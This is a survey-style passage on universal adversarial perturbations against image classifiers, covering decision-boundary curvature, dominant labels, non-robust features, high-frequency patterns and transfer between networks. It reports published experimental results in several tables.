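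They consider a classifier with two labels and the inputs that it labels positive, meaning f(x) > 0. The margin of x is f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂, which estimates the distance to the boundary. A subspace V is viable if most gradients have a substantial component in it. Formally, for a share of at least 1 − δ of inputs, the projection of the unit gradient onto V has length at least α. (These δ and α are different from the ones above.) If the gradient also changes smoothly from point to point and has at least a minimum size on a share 1 − γ of inputs, then for a perturbation of length ε in V that is not too large,

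fooling rate ≥ P( margin ≤ αε/2 ) − δ − γ

The perturbation fools the classifier on every input whose margin is small compared with the component of the perturbation that reduces that margin. Stronger alignment gives a larger α and a higher guaranteed fooling rate.

The theory also gives a condition for aligned gradients. If the top k eigenvalues of the gradient directions' covariance matrix make up a share s_k of the sum of all its eigenvalues, the span of the corresponding eigenvectors is viable with δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²). For example, if one direction accounted for 90% of the sum, at least about 87% of the gradients would have a component of α = 0.5 or more along it. This helps explain why the singular-vector attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets works.

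Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bound on two-layer ReLU networks with random hidden weights and on a LeNet trained to tell handwritten zeros from eights. The largest eigenvalue they estimated from 1,000 gradients was far above the rest. The fooling rate rose rapidly with the length of the step along the corresponding eigenvector, and the measured rates were consistent with the bound.

The account by Dohmatob and colleagues does not require positive curvature. One version assumes that the gradient barely changes near each input, which they report observing in fully trained ReLU networks. The disagreement with the 2017 analysis is smaller than it seems, because the two theories define success differently. Dohmatob and colleagues count only inputs from one class, and they let each input have its own sign and step length along the shared line. Flat boundaries are enough to produce such a direction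 for one class of a two-label problem, but curvature matters when the attacker must add the same vector to every image.

Their paper contains one result about a single fixed vector, and it depends on the boundary being curved. Suppose the inputs with a positive label are uniformly distributed in a ball. Then a shift in any direction by a fraction ε of the radius moves at least 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of them out of the ball. With d = 150,528, a shift of less than 1% of the radius changes the label of at least 80% of these inputs. This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface, and the surface curves toward the inputs in every direction.

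The theorem extends to any bounded region that the inputs fill uniformly, but real images aren't distributed this way. If they were, random noise would be nearly as effective as a universal perturbation, but on CaffeNet, noise at 4% of the typical image norm changes only 10% of labels.

### Suppressing the shared directions

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues propose that if a shared subspace of positive curvature causes the vulnerability, the key to a robust classifier is suppressing that subspace, perhaps by adding a penalty during training. This assumes that the curved directions are a defect that a network could lose without harm.

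Jetley and colleagues found otherwise. They adapted the same curvature method to individual classes. For each label c, they pushed images of other classes to the boundary with c, averaged the Hessians at those points and ranked the eigenvectors of the average from most positive to most negative curvature. They tested networks including Network-in-Network and AlexNet on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, in a simplified form of the experiment, ImageNet.

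Adding or subtracting the most positively curved direction for "frog" raised an image's frog score. For example, the classifier labeled a picture of a deer with a faint diamond pattern as a frog. Moving images along negatively curved directions lowered the frog score, and the classifier labeled frogs as something else. Moving them along flat directions hardly changed the scores over a wide range.

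The score curves had almost the same shape for every image, shifted up or down. In other words, the score of class c splits approximately into two parts:

f_c(x) ≈ G(component of x along the direction) + H(everything else in x)

If the contribution of v to the score doesn't depend on the rest of the image, a vector that helps push one image across a boundary also helps push the others. This is perhaps the most direct explanation of universality in the geometric literature. The independence holds only approximately and only for some directions, but Jetley and colleagues measured it on real networks.

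To find out what the networks use these directions for, they then projected the images onto the subspace of the d most curved directions per class, discarding everything else, and measured accuracy as d grew. Relatively few curved directions were often enough to recover most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions recovered far less. Training and test accuracy rose together, so the networks had not merely memorised quirks of their training images.

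Per-image and universal perturbations both had most of their length in the subspaces that contributed most to accuracy. When the researchers restricted DeepFool to a chosen subspace, it found small perturbations only if that subspace also supported classification.

This fits the measurements of Fawzi and colleagues. Two random images differ very little along the curved directions, yet the networks' labels depend largely on these directions. The networks evidently amplify a small part of the variation between images, so an attacker who changes that part directly needs only a small perturbation.

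The simplification mentioned above also weakens the case for curvature as a separate cause. Jetley and colleagues noticed that the directions with high curvature also had steep score gradients over a fairly large interval. They replaced the Hessians with the singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, which are essentially gradients, and obtained the same pattern of accuracy. In the 2017 LeNet experiment, however, the curved subspace was clearly a better source of universal perturbations than the subspace of normals. Gradients thus seem to identify the right family of directions, and curvature may show which of them work with the same sign for every image.

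If classification and attack rely on the same directions, removing those directions should reduce both the classifier's accuracy and the attack's effect. Jetley and colleagues illustrated this with image compression, a popular defence at the time. They removed fine detail from each ImageNet picture by shrinking it and enlarging it again before passing it to AlexNet. They applied per-image DeepFool perturbations, computed for the network without this step, at their original size and at ten times that size.

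| Picture shrunk to | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original size | Fooling rate, ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to 100 pixels seems to defend well against the original perturbations, but it lowers accuracy by almost ten points. Enlarging the perturbations restores most of their effect, and their norm is still only about 1.5% of the image's. An attacker who recomputes the perturbations for the shrunken images does not need to enlarge them.

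The experiments show that removing these directions from a trained network lowers its accuracy. They don't show that every accurate classifier must depend on them, because the researchers only studied networks that were already trained. A network trained with a different objective might use other features. Paiton and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that adversarial training of an otherwise identical network made its decision boundary flatter and moved it further from the images. In their measurements, the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

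## Dominant labels and perturbations that act as features

The shape of the decision boundaries explains how one vector can change most labels, but not which labels the images receive instead. To study this in GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) drew a graph with a node for each label and an arrow from label i to label j whenever the universal perturbation sent most images of class i to label j. The graph split into separate pieces, and within each piece nearly all the arrows led to one label, which they called dominant. A dominant label receives a large share of the perturbed images, whatever the images show.

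The iterative algorithm is not designed to produce any particular label, so the dominant labels emerged without being chosen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized that these labels occupy large regions of the input space and are therefore good targets for most images.

### How many images share one label

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, counted the labels VGG-19 gives to ImageNet images under five attacks. The last row shows their own attack, which adjusts the perturbation v until the network's output for x + v points in the same direction as its output for v alone.

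| Attack on VGG-19 | Fooling rate | Share of images at the most frequent label | Share at the five most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative algorithm | 77.8% | 15.7% | 35.0% |
| Generator of Poursaeed and colleagues | 80.1% | 8.1% | 26.0% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Small batches, untargeted | 95.0% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| Dominant pattern | 97.5% | 92.9% | 95.5% |

NAG changes the labels of more images than the iterative algorithm but spreads those images over many more new labels. Its training rewards variety, and the 1.6% may combine results from several of its perturbations, so a single perturbation could concentrate the images on fewer labels. Even so, the first three rows show that a perturbation can fool a network on most images without sending most of them to the same label.

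The strongest attacks concentrate the images on dominant labels, partly because of how they work. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that their untargeted loss lets the gradient raise the score of the strongest rival label, so the search can find a dominant label by itself. This process probably reinforces itself, because once the same label is the strongest rival for many images in a batch, their gradients align, and each step makes it the strongest rival for more images.

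In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) repeated the count on six convolutional networks and three vision transformers from the DeiT family (2021). Their attack lowers the cosine similarity between the features of x and x + v in the layer just before the final linear layer. The ℓ∞ norm of v is at most 10/255.

| Network | Fooling rate | Share at the most frequent label | Share at the five most frequent |
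|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

Each label accounts for about 0.1% of clean images. The attack doesn't target a particular label, but every network except AlexNet assigns a single label to more than half of the perturbed images. On all nine networks, the most frequent label is also the one the network assigns to the perturbation alone.

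Ye and colleagues seem to have computed and tested these perturbations on the same 50,000 validation images. That could inflate the rates, but not by much, since perturbations computed from only 1,000 of the images scored less than one point lower on the convolutional networks.

The data-free attack PSP-UAP had little effect on DeiT3, a later transformer than DeiT. In the transformer rows, the rates on DeiT are 83 to 93% with real images and a loss on the last features. The networks differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that PSP-UAP's poor result was largely due to the attack itself, as its designers thought. Dominant labels also occur in transformers, not only in convolutional networks.

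### Does the dominant label have the largest region?

If a label dominates because its region is unusually large, it should dominate whatever attack and images are used. In the 2021 experiments, Ye and colleagues got the same dominant label each time they repeated a computation, but sometimes a different one when they changed the images. For ResNet-152, the label was "theater curtain" with both ImageNet and COCO photographs, and the 2022 attack also led to that label. For VGG-16, it was "sock" with ImageNet, "church" with COCO and "brain coral" with artificial images.

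VGG-19 is the clearest counterexample. One attack sends 93% of images to "common iguana" and the other sends 93% to "brain coral", so a single large region can't explain why both labels dominate.

A second prediction is that other labels should be much harder to reach. In 2022, Ye and colleagues added a term for a chosen target to their loss and targeted ten arbitrary labels on VGG-16, numbers 1, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. The dominant label, "brain coral", which the untargeted attack had found, was the easiest target, with a targeted fooling rate of 93.7%. But the attack still moved between 72.7% and 83.7% of the photographs to the chosen label when it targeted the ten arbitrary ones.

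These results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the regions of many labels lie close to most photographs along suitable directions, and an untargeted attack finds one that is especially easy to reach. The share of the whole input space that a label fills may matter little, because nearly all of that space is static that looks nothing like a photograph.

The effect also appears outside image recognition. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested several hypotheses about dominant classes using spoken command classification. They explain these classes by geometry and by the features in the data. The second explanation has led to more experiments on images.

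### Neural collapse

*FG-UAP* traces the effect to neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, the last-layer features of images in the same class become nearly identical. Let h be the features of one image, μ_c the average for its class c, and Σ_W the covariance within classes:

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all images

Neural collapse means that Σ_W shrinks towards zero. Ye and colleagues reason that a trained network has already discarded most of the differences between images, so a perturbation that works on a few will work on the rest. They therefore attack the layer where the collapse happens, and their fooling rates are higher than those of the earlier attacks they compare against.

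The reasoning explains why a perturbation would transfer within a class, but not across classes. If all the dogs have nearly the same features, a perturbation that fools the network on one dog should fool it on the others. But the collapse is within classes, and the averages of different classes stay apart, as they must for the network to be accurate. A universal perturbation has to work on dogs, trucks and mushrooms at once. Ye and colleagues computed perturbations from only 32 images, with random flips and rotations, and still fooled the six convolutional networks on 88 to 97% of the validation set. Those 32 images show at most 32 of the 1,000 classes, so something that the classes share must explain why the perturbations work on the others.

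They also measured collapse before and after the attack as Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. With a single feature, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. The value fell after they added the perturbation, so the collapse became stronger. But for the perturbed images, they defined the classes by the network's predictions. A linear layer makes those predictions from the same features, so images that share a predicted label tend to have similar features anyway. The measurement therefore adds little evidence beyond the dominance ratios.

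### The perturbation as signal, the photograph as noise

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a universal perturbation contains the features that decide the network's output, while the photograph it is added to acts as noise. This reverses the usual description of an adversarial image as a photograph with a little noise added.

Their method compares the network's response to two inputs with its response to the sum. Take two inputs a and b, and let c = a + b. The network turns each of the three into a list of logits, one per label: L_a, L_b and L_c. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely two such lists rise and fall together:

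PCC(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If L_c correlates more strongly with L_b than with L_a, the researchers conclude that b contributed more to the output.

They first tried this on two ordinary photographs added together. The logits of the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of one photograph and 0.19 with those of the other, and VGG-19 gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". They then repeated the test with 1,000 random pairs. In 445 of them, the sum received the label of one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received a third label, and the two correlations were closer, averaging 0.63 and 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the 445 pairs.

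In the main experiments a is always one photograph, and b is noise or a perturbation. The targeted perturbations aim at "sea lion".

| What the researchers added | Correlation of the sum with the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the added input |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | High (0.91 for σ = 0.1) | Low |
| Universal perturbation, targeted | Near zero | Much higher |
| Universal perturbation, untargeted | Lower than for the perturbation | Higher, but less clearly |
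| Per-image perturbation | Higher than for the perturbation | Low |

Noise with σ = 0.1, a standard deviation of about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, mostly preserves the photograph's logits. The universal perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 10 but preserves almost nothing of them.

Per-image perturbations change the label, but in this test they look like noise on their own, and the logits of the perturbed photograph still resemble those of the original. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with the image it was computed for.

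### What the correlation can show

The correlation coefficient compares all 1,000 logits, while the predicted label depends only on the largest. Suppose a photograph's logits have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the top label scores 12. An attack that raises one other label from 0 to 13 changes the prediction, but the correlation between the old and new logits is still 0.98. A high correlation with the photograph's logits is therefore compatible with a wrong label, as the per-image attacks illustrate. A correlation near zero is a much stronger finding, because it means the photograph has lost its influence on nearly all the logits.

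The main experiments use one network, one target and one photograph. That photograph had a correlation of only 0.19 in the first test, so another photograph had already overwhelmed it. An image with a stronger response might have kept more of its logits.

Later work supports the claim that universal perturbations act as features. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues averaged the logits of many perturbed images and found the average roughly proportional to the logits of the perturbation alone, even for untargeted perturbations. As the perturbation was optimised, its influence on the output grew along with the fooling rate.

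Ye and colleagues (2021) tracked how a universal perturbation v comes to dominate an image x across the layers of VGG-19. For 10,000 test images, they used a measure of structural similarity to compare the activations of x + v with those of x and of v. In the early layers, the activations of x + v resemble those of x. They gradually shift toward those of v, and the shift is complete by the last convolutional layer.

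They then froze VGG-19's convolutional layers and retrained only its final layers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, reaching 87% accuracy. The perturbation computed on the original ImageNet network sent 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images to "frog". Its fooling rate was 89.5%, and the maximum was 90% because about a tenth of the images already had that label. The retrained network no longer outputs ImageNet labels, so the perturbation must act on the features from the frozen layers.

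Some of this follows from the attack's success. If adding v makes the network classify almost every photograph as "sea lion", that label must have the highest logit for almost every sum of photograph and perturbation. But success doesn't imply that the perturbation alone produces the same pattern of logits, and the per-image attacks succeed without this property. The 2020 account also correctly predicts that unrelated photographs can replace the training images. It doesn't explain why a trained network responds so strongly to a faint pattern.

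### Non-robust features

A universal perturbation may fool a network because its pattern resembles something that helps the network classify. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this explanation for per-image perturbations in 2019. In their framework, a feature is any function of the input, and it is useful if it correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if the correlation holds under every allowed perturbation. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. On this view, networks are fragile because they learned real regularities that people don't notice.

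Their test needs no theory of what the features look like. It trains a new network on images in which only the perturbation tells the label:

1. Take a training image x and choose a new label t at random, ignoring what the image shows.
2. Compute a small perturbation δ that makes a trained network classify x + δ as t.
3. Store x + δ with the label t.
4. Train a fresh network on the resulting dataset, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

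Nearly every image in this dataset looks mislabelled to a person. A network can learn about boats from a picture of a dog labelled "boat" only if the perturbation contains some signal that also occurs in real pictures of boats.

Park and colleagues ran this experiment with per-image and universal perturbations under the same ℓ2 budget. The classifier was a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, and it reached 95.7% accuracy when trained normally. They kept only the images on which the universal perturbation succeeded and cut the per-image dataset to match.

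| Dataset and budget | Accuracy after training on per-image perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes, ℓ2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, ℓ∞ | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Chance accuracy is 10%, so universal perturbations contain some signal that carries over to real images, but much less than per-image perturbations do. For comparison, a ResNet-18 whose internal features stay at their random starting values reaches more than 30%.

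With a score that low, the signal might not come from non-robust features. A small perturbation towards "bird" could make an image look slightly more bird-like to people too, and a network could learn from that. To check, Park and colleagues built an ℓ∞ dataset in which each class always receives the label of the next class in a fixed cycle. The visible content then consistently matches the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the real test set. Accuracy was still up to 19.1%, so a small part of the signal does come from non-robust features.

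They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed from K images each, starting with the per-image case, K = 1.

| Images per perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the real test set | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The accuracy drops 17 points from one image to two, stays near 60% up to eight, and then falls sharply. The last figure is below 23.2%, probably because Park and colleagues used fixed training settings here instead of choosing the best ones.

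Having to work on two images at once seems to change the kind of pattern the attack finds, not only its strength. If the early drop came only from two images sharing one budget, with each getting about half, a per-image perturbation with half the budget should do as badly as a full-budget one shared by two images. Instead it gave 76.6%, slightly better than with the full budget.

Making the images more alike hardly helped. Perturbations computed for images from one class gave 23.9%, and those for a single breed or model within a class gave 27.1%, which still loses most of the signal.

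### Recognisable patches and shifted patterns

The patterns become easier for people to recognise as the useful signal shrinks. When magnified, the universal perturbations from Park and colleagues show shapes like bird heads, cat faces and the outlines of cars, whereas per-image perturbations look like static. The shapes become clear only at about 64 images or more, well after the useful signal has faded.

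To test whether the network responds to these shapes, they cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation, each covering about an eighth of the image, and added each square separately to test images. They first scaled the ℓ2 squares to equal norm so that a square would not be more effective just because its norm was larger. The squares that most often produced the target label were those in which the target was easiest to see, as judged by eye.

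The weak squares also contribute to the attack. Under the ℓ∞ budget, blanking them out lowered the success rate, and so did replacing them with copies of the best square.

Park and colleagues also shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically, wrapping them around at the image edges. Per-image perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels did no better than chance, while universal ones kept some of their effect over much larger shifts.

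A universal perturbation should still work after a small shift, for a simple reason. Let T be the shift and v a universal perturbation for the label t. A shifted photograph T(x) is still a photograph, so the classifier should label T(x) + v as t. Shifting the sum back gives x + T⁻¹(v), which a classifier that ignores small shifts will also label t. Since x could be almost any photograph, T⁻¹(v) is itself a universal perturbation. The shift result therefore follows from universality and the network's insensitivity to small shifts, so it is weak evidence that the pattern means anything to a person.

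Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took small inner products between perturbations as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues doubt that inner products in pixel space measure diversity properly, because when they repeatedly computed perturbations for one target, the results looked much alike. Two copies of the same bird head a few pixels apart can be nearly perpendicular as vectors, although the network responds to both in the same way.

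### Two meanings of "feature"

Zhang and colleagues say that a universal perturbation contains dominant features, and Park and colleagues say that it contains little useful signal. These claims are compatible because the first is about how the attacked network responds to the perturbation, and the second is about what a new network can learn from it about real images, as measured with the relabelled dataset.

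A network can respond strongly to a pattern that seldom occurs in photographs. The pattern would control that network's output, but learning to connect it with "bird" would do little to help a new network recognize real birds. Park and colleagues call the 2020 analysis complementary to their own and note that a dominant pattern should still have its effect when moved around.

Zhang and colleagues find that a network responds to a per-image perturbation alone as it would to noise, while the relabelled dataset shows that per-image perturbations contain most of the useful signal. These results can be reconciled because the fresh network trains on x + δ, never on δ alone, and Zhang and colleagues hold that the features form in this combination. A per-image perturbation can alter many weak cues already present in its image, whereas a universal one has to add its own cue, strong enough to override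 any background. This would explain why universal perturbations are both more dominant and less informative, although neither group tests the explanation directly.

So the evidence supports only a narrow version of the idea that universal perturbations exploit what makes networks accurate. The perturbations use non-robust features, but these account for only a small part of the accuracy that networks can get from non-robust features in general. Jetley and colleagues found that classification and attack share the same directions, but their finding concerns whole subspaces. A single fixed vector may contain little of the information in its subspace.

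### High frequencies

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad and smooth (low frequency) to fine and rapidly changing (high frequency). Photographs have most of their energy at low and medium frequencies. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, argue that universal perturbations influence a network's prediction more than the photograph does because networks are highly sensitive to high frequencies.

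They took the idea partly from a related problem, hiding one picture inside another. An encoder network turns a secret picture into a faint perturbation that can be added to any cover picture, and a decoder network recovers the secret from the sum. The average error per pixel value was 3.52 with the cover and 1.98 with the perturbation alone, so the cover only interferes with recovery. The trained encoder hid the secret in high frequencies.

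To see why, Zhang and colleagues fixed the encoder so that it just divided the secret picture by ten, and trained only the decoder. The decoder could recover the secret from the perturbation alone, but not after the perturbation was added to a photograph. A faint copy of a picture gets lost among the photograph's low frequencies, while fine detail stays distinct from them. Secrets should therefore be harder to recover from covers with a lot of fine detail, and the error did rise from 1.85 with single-colour covers to 98.33 with random noise.

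The parallel with classifiers is imperfect, because the decoder is trained to read the hidden pattern and a classifier is not. For classifiers, the researchers added a photograph I to an image P that contained only one band of frequencies at a chosen magnitude, then compared the logits of I + P with those of I and of P. Raising the magnitude or the frequency of P increased its influence over the output, and frequency had at least as large an effect as magnitude.

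They also computed universal perturbations with a filter that removes the low frequencies at every step.

| Perturbation | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 94.4% | 86.0% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 86.7% |
| High frequencies only | 91.1% | 84.4% | 92.3% | 90.1% | 78.4% |

The filter lowers the fooling rate by 0.3 to 8.3 points, so high frequencies are nearly enough for a strong attack, and Zhang and colleagues report that the filtered perturbations are harder to see. They also call universal perturbations that fool most images a strictly high-frequency phenomenon, unlike per-image perturbations. These fooling rates alone can't establish that, because they don't rule out smooth patterns that also fool most images.

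The frequency account is compatible with the bird heads that Park and colleagues found, because the outline of a head consists of edges, which are high-frequency content. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) had earlier found that ImageNet networks rely on texture more than on shape, which also supports this account. A faint pattern of edges and textures differs from most of what a photograph contains, and it falls in the frequency range where these networks respond most strongly.

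## Transfer to models the perturbation was not built on

A doubly universal perturbation works on most images and on several networks, so it is what an attacker without the target's weights needs. In the notation of the first section, one vector v within the budget ξ must satisfy

P_{x∼μ}( k̂_j(x + v) ≠ k̂_j(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every classifier k̂_j in some set, although the attacker computed v on only one of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set no value of δ for this and say only that their perturbations are doubly universal "to some extent".

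### The six-network matrix

"Universal adversarial perturbations" presents its evidence for transfer as a matrix of fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with an ℓ∞ budget of ξ = 10. Each row is the network used to compute the perturbation v, and each column is the network v was tested on.

| Computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
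| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues single out VGG-19, whose perturbation changes more than 53% of labels on every other network. The minimum for VGG-16 is slightly higher, at 55.8%. Perturbations built on the other four networks change only 39 to 51% of labels on other models, except between VGG-F and CaffeNet, two similar networks, where the rate is 72 to 74%. Random noise with the same size limit changes 8 to 13% of labels on networks of this generation, so even the lowest transfer rate is a real effect.

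The matrix isn't symmetric. VGG-16's perturbation changes 55.8% of CaffeNet's labels, while CaffeNet's changes only 39.9% of VGG-16's.

The best substitute depends on the attack, and it is not always a VGG network. In 2016, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 were the two worst sources. With PSP-UAP, the 2025 data-free attack by Lee and colleagues, ResNet-152 is the best of five sources. The perturbation built on it changes 88.6% of labels on VGG-16, compared with 47.0% in the matrix above, at the same budget and by the same measure. With SGA-UAP, a 2023 attack that uses training images, the best source is GoogLeNet.

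The perturbation budget matters even more for transfer than for attacks on the source network. Lee and colleagues computed PSP-UAP perturbations on ResNet-50 at three ℓ∞ budgets and tested them on three other convolutional networks.

| Budget | ResNet-50 itself | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v3 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.4% | 50.9% | 54.1% | 29.0% |
| 10/255 | 77.6% | 66.1% | 70.5% | 42.3% |
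| 16/255 | 94.9% | 90.5% | 90.4% | 74.2% |

Doubling the budget raises the transfer rate by 28 points on ResNet-50 and 45 points on Inception-v3. A rate measured at 16/255 is therefore weak evidence of how well the same attack would do at 8/255.

### Changing a label and choosing one

All these figures count any change of label. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a transferred perturbation produces the attacker's chosen label. They computed perturbations aimed at "sea lion" from COCO photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and tested each on five networks. Each cell gives the untargeted fooling rate, then the targeted fooling rate, both in percent.

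| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5 / 49.6 | 54.8 / 0.01 | 60.4 / 0.13 | 58.7 / 0.09 | 47.0 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3 / 0.02 | 75.5 / 62.1 | 50.5 / 0.17 | 48.8 / 0.14 | 34.9 / 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | 53.7 / 0.03 | 41.3 / 0.02 | 93.6 / 82.9 | 83.0 / 13.7 | 36.7 / 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 53.7 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.02 | 83.4 / 44.5 | 92.5 / 75.6 | 35.4 / 0.01 |
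| ResNet-152 | 54.5 / 0.03 | 42.4 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 1.63 | 55.1 / 1.05 | 80.5 / 70.2 |

Between different families of network, the untargeted rates range from 35 to 60%, but the targeted rate never exceeds 1.63% and is below 0.35% in 16 of the 18 cases. A rate of 0.01% is about five images in 50,000, fewer than the fifty or so real photographs of sea lions in an ImageNet set of that size. The other networks evidently don't recognize the pattern as a sea lion at all.

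VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, are the exception. A perturbation built on VGG-19 makes VGG-16 classify 44.5% of images as "sea lion", but one built on VGG-16 makes VGG-19 do so for only 13.7%. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on per-image perturbations also found that targeted attacks transfer poorly between model families and better within one.

The untargeted column may also overstate the transfer because, as noted earlier, the 2020 paper's rate may count images that the network mislabels without any perturbation. In the compression experiment of Jetley and colleagues, AlexNet mislabels about 42% of clean ImageNet images. Perturbations from four quite different networks all score between 53 and 55% on AlexNet, as one would expect if most of that figure were clean error. If the rate does include clean errors, the transferred perturbations add roughly 12 points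 on AlexNet, about the same as the effect of random noise.

The experiment covers one target label, and a perturbation designed to produce that label may transfer worse than one designed to cause any label change. Even so, the gap between the two measures is wide enough to qualify the claim that these perturbations transfer well. A transferred universal perturbation can make an unknown network unreliable, but in these tests it gave the attacker almost no control over the predicted label.

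### Universal and per-image perturbations compared

Targeted transfer sometimes works, and Park and colleagues used it to compare universal perturbations with per-image ones. They used a ten-class version of ImageNet, where any particular label is much easier to reach than it is among 1,000 classes. They computed both kinds of perturbation on a ResNet-18, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.0, and measured how often two other networks gave the perturbed image the target label. These were a ResNet-18 initialized with different random weights and a VGG-16.

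Comparing raw transfer rates would have been unfair to the universal perturbation, because at this budget it fails to fool the source network on some images, while per-image perturbations succeed on all of them. Suppose the universal perturbation works on 70% of images, the per-image attack works on all of them, and any successful image has a 50% chance of also fooling the second network. The raw transfer rates would be 35% and 50%, even though both kinds transfer equally well once they have fooled the source network.

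Park and colleagues therefore kept only the perturbed images that the source network misclassified, which makes both rates in the example 50%. They also left out images that already belonged to the target class, because correctly labeling a bird as "bird" would otherwise count as a successful attack.

After this normalization, the per-image perturbations still transferred better to both networks for every target class. The filter probably favours the universal perturbations, since the images that a single fixed pattern fools are likely to be easy to fool. The filter is therefore unlikely to explain why the universal perturbations transferred less well.

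The filter doesn't account for how far each image moves past the source network's decision boundary. A per-image attack can use its whole budget to push one photograph far past the boundary, while a universal perturbation may move many of its images only just across. The filter counts both as successes, but the image pushed further has more margin to remain misclassified when the network changes. Park and colleagues explain the result differently. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they attribute transfer to non-robust features that several networks learn from the same data, and conclude that the features in universal perturbations are less widely shared. Their experiments with relabelled datasets independently support this explanation, since new networks learned much less from datasets made with universal perturbations than from those made with per-image ones.

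### Why a pattern carries over

The geometric account attributes transfer to the curved directions described in the section on decision boundaries. If the boundaries of two networks bend toward the images along the same directions, a vector that exploits the bending in one network should also work on the other. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used principal angles to compare the curved subspaces of LeNet and Network-in-Network, both trained on CIFAR-10. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors that are perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspace. A cosine of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction.

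The first few angles between the curved subspaces of CaffeNet and VGG-16 were very small, much smaller than those between random subspaces, so the two networks share some of their curved directions. In most cross-sections of VGG-16's boundary along a single direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace, the boundary bent toward the image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the shared subspace explains transfer, but they don't compare the angles with transfer rates. Partial sharing would be consistent with partial transfer. If two networks had 25 of 100 curved directions in common, a random vector from the first network's subspace would have about a quarter of its squared length, or half its length, along the shared directions. The explanation also doesn't cover which label an image receives after crossing a boundary, so it is compatible with the failure of targeted transfer. By itself,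 it can't explain why the six-network matrix is asymmetric, because the principal angles between two subspaces are the same in both directions. Some networks must also be easier to disturb than others, or have stronger curvature along the shared directions.

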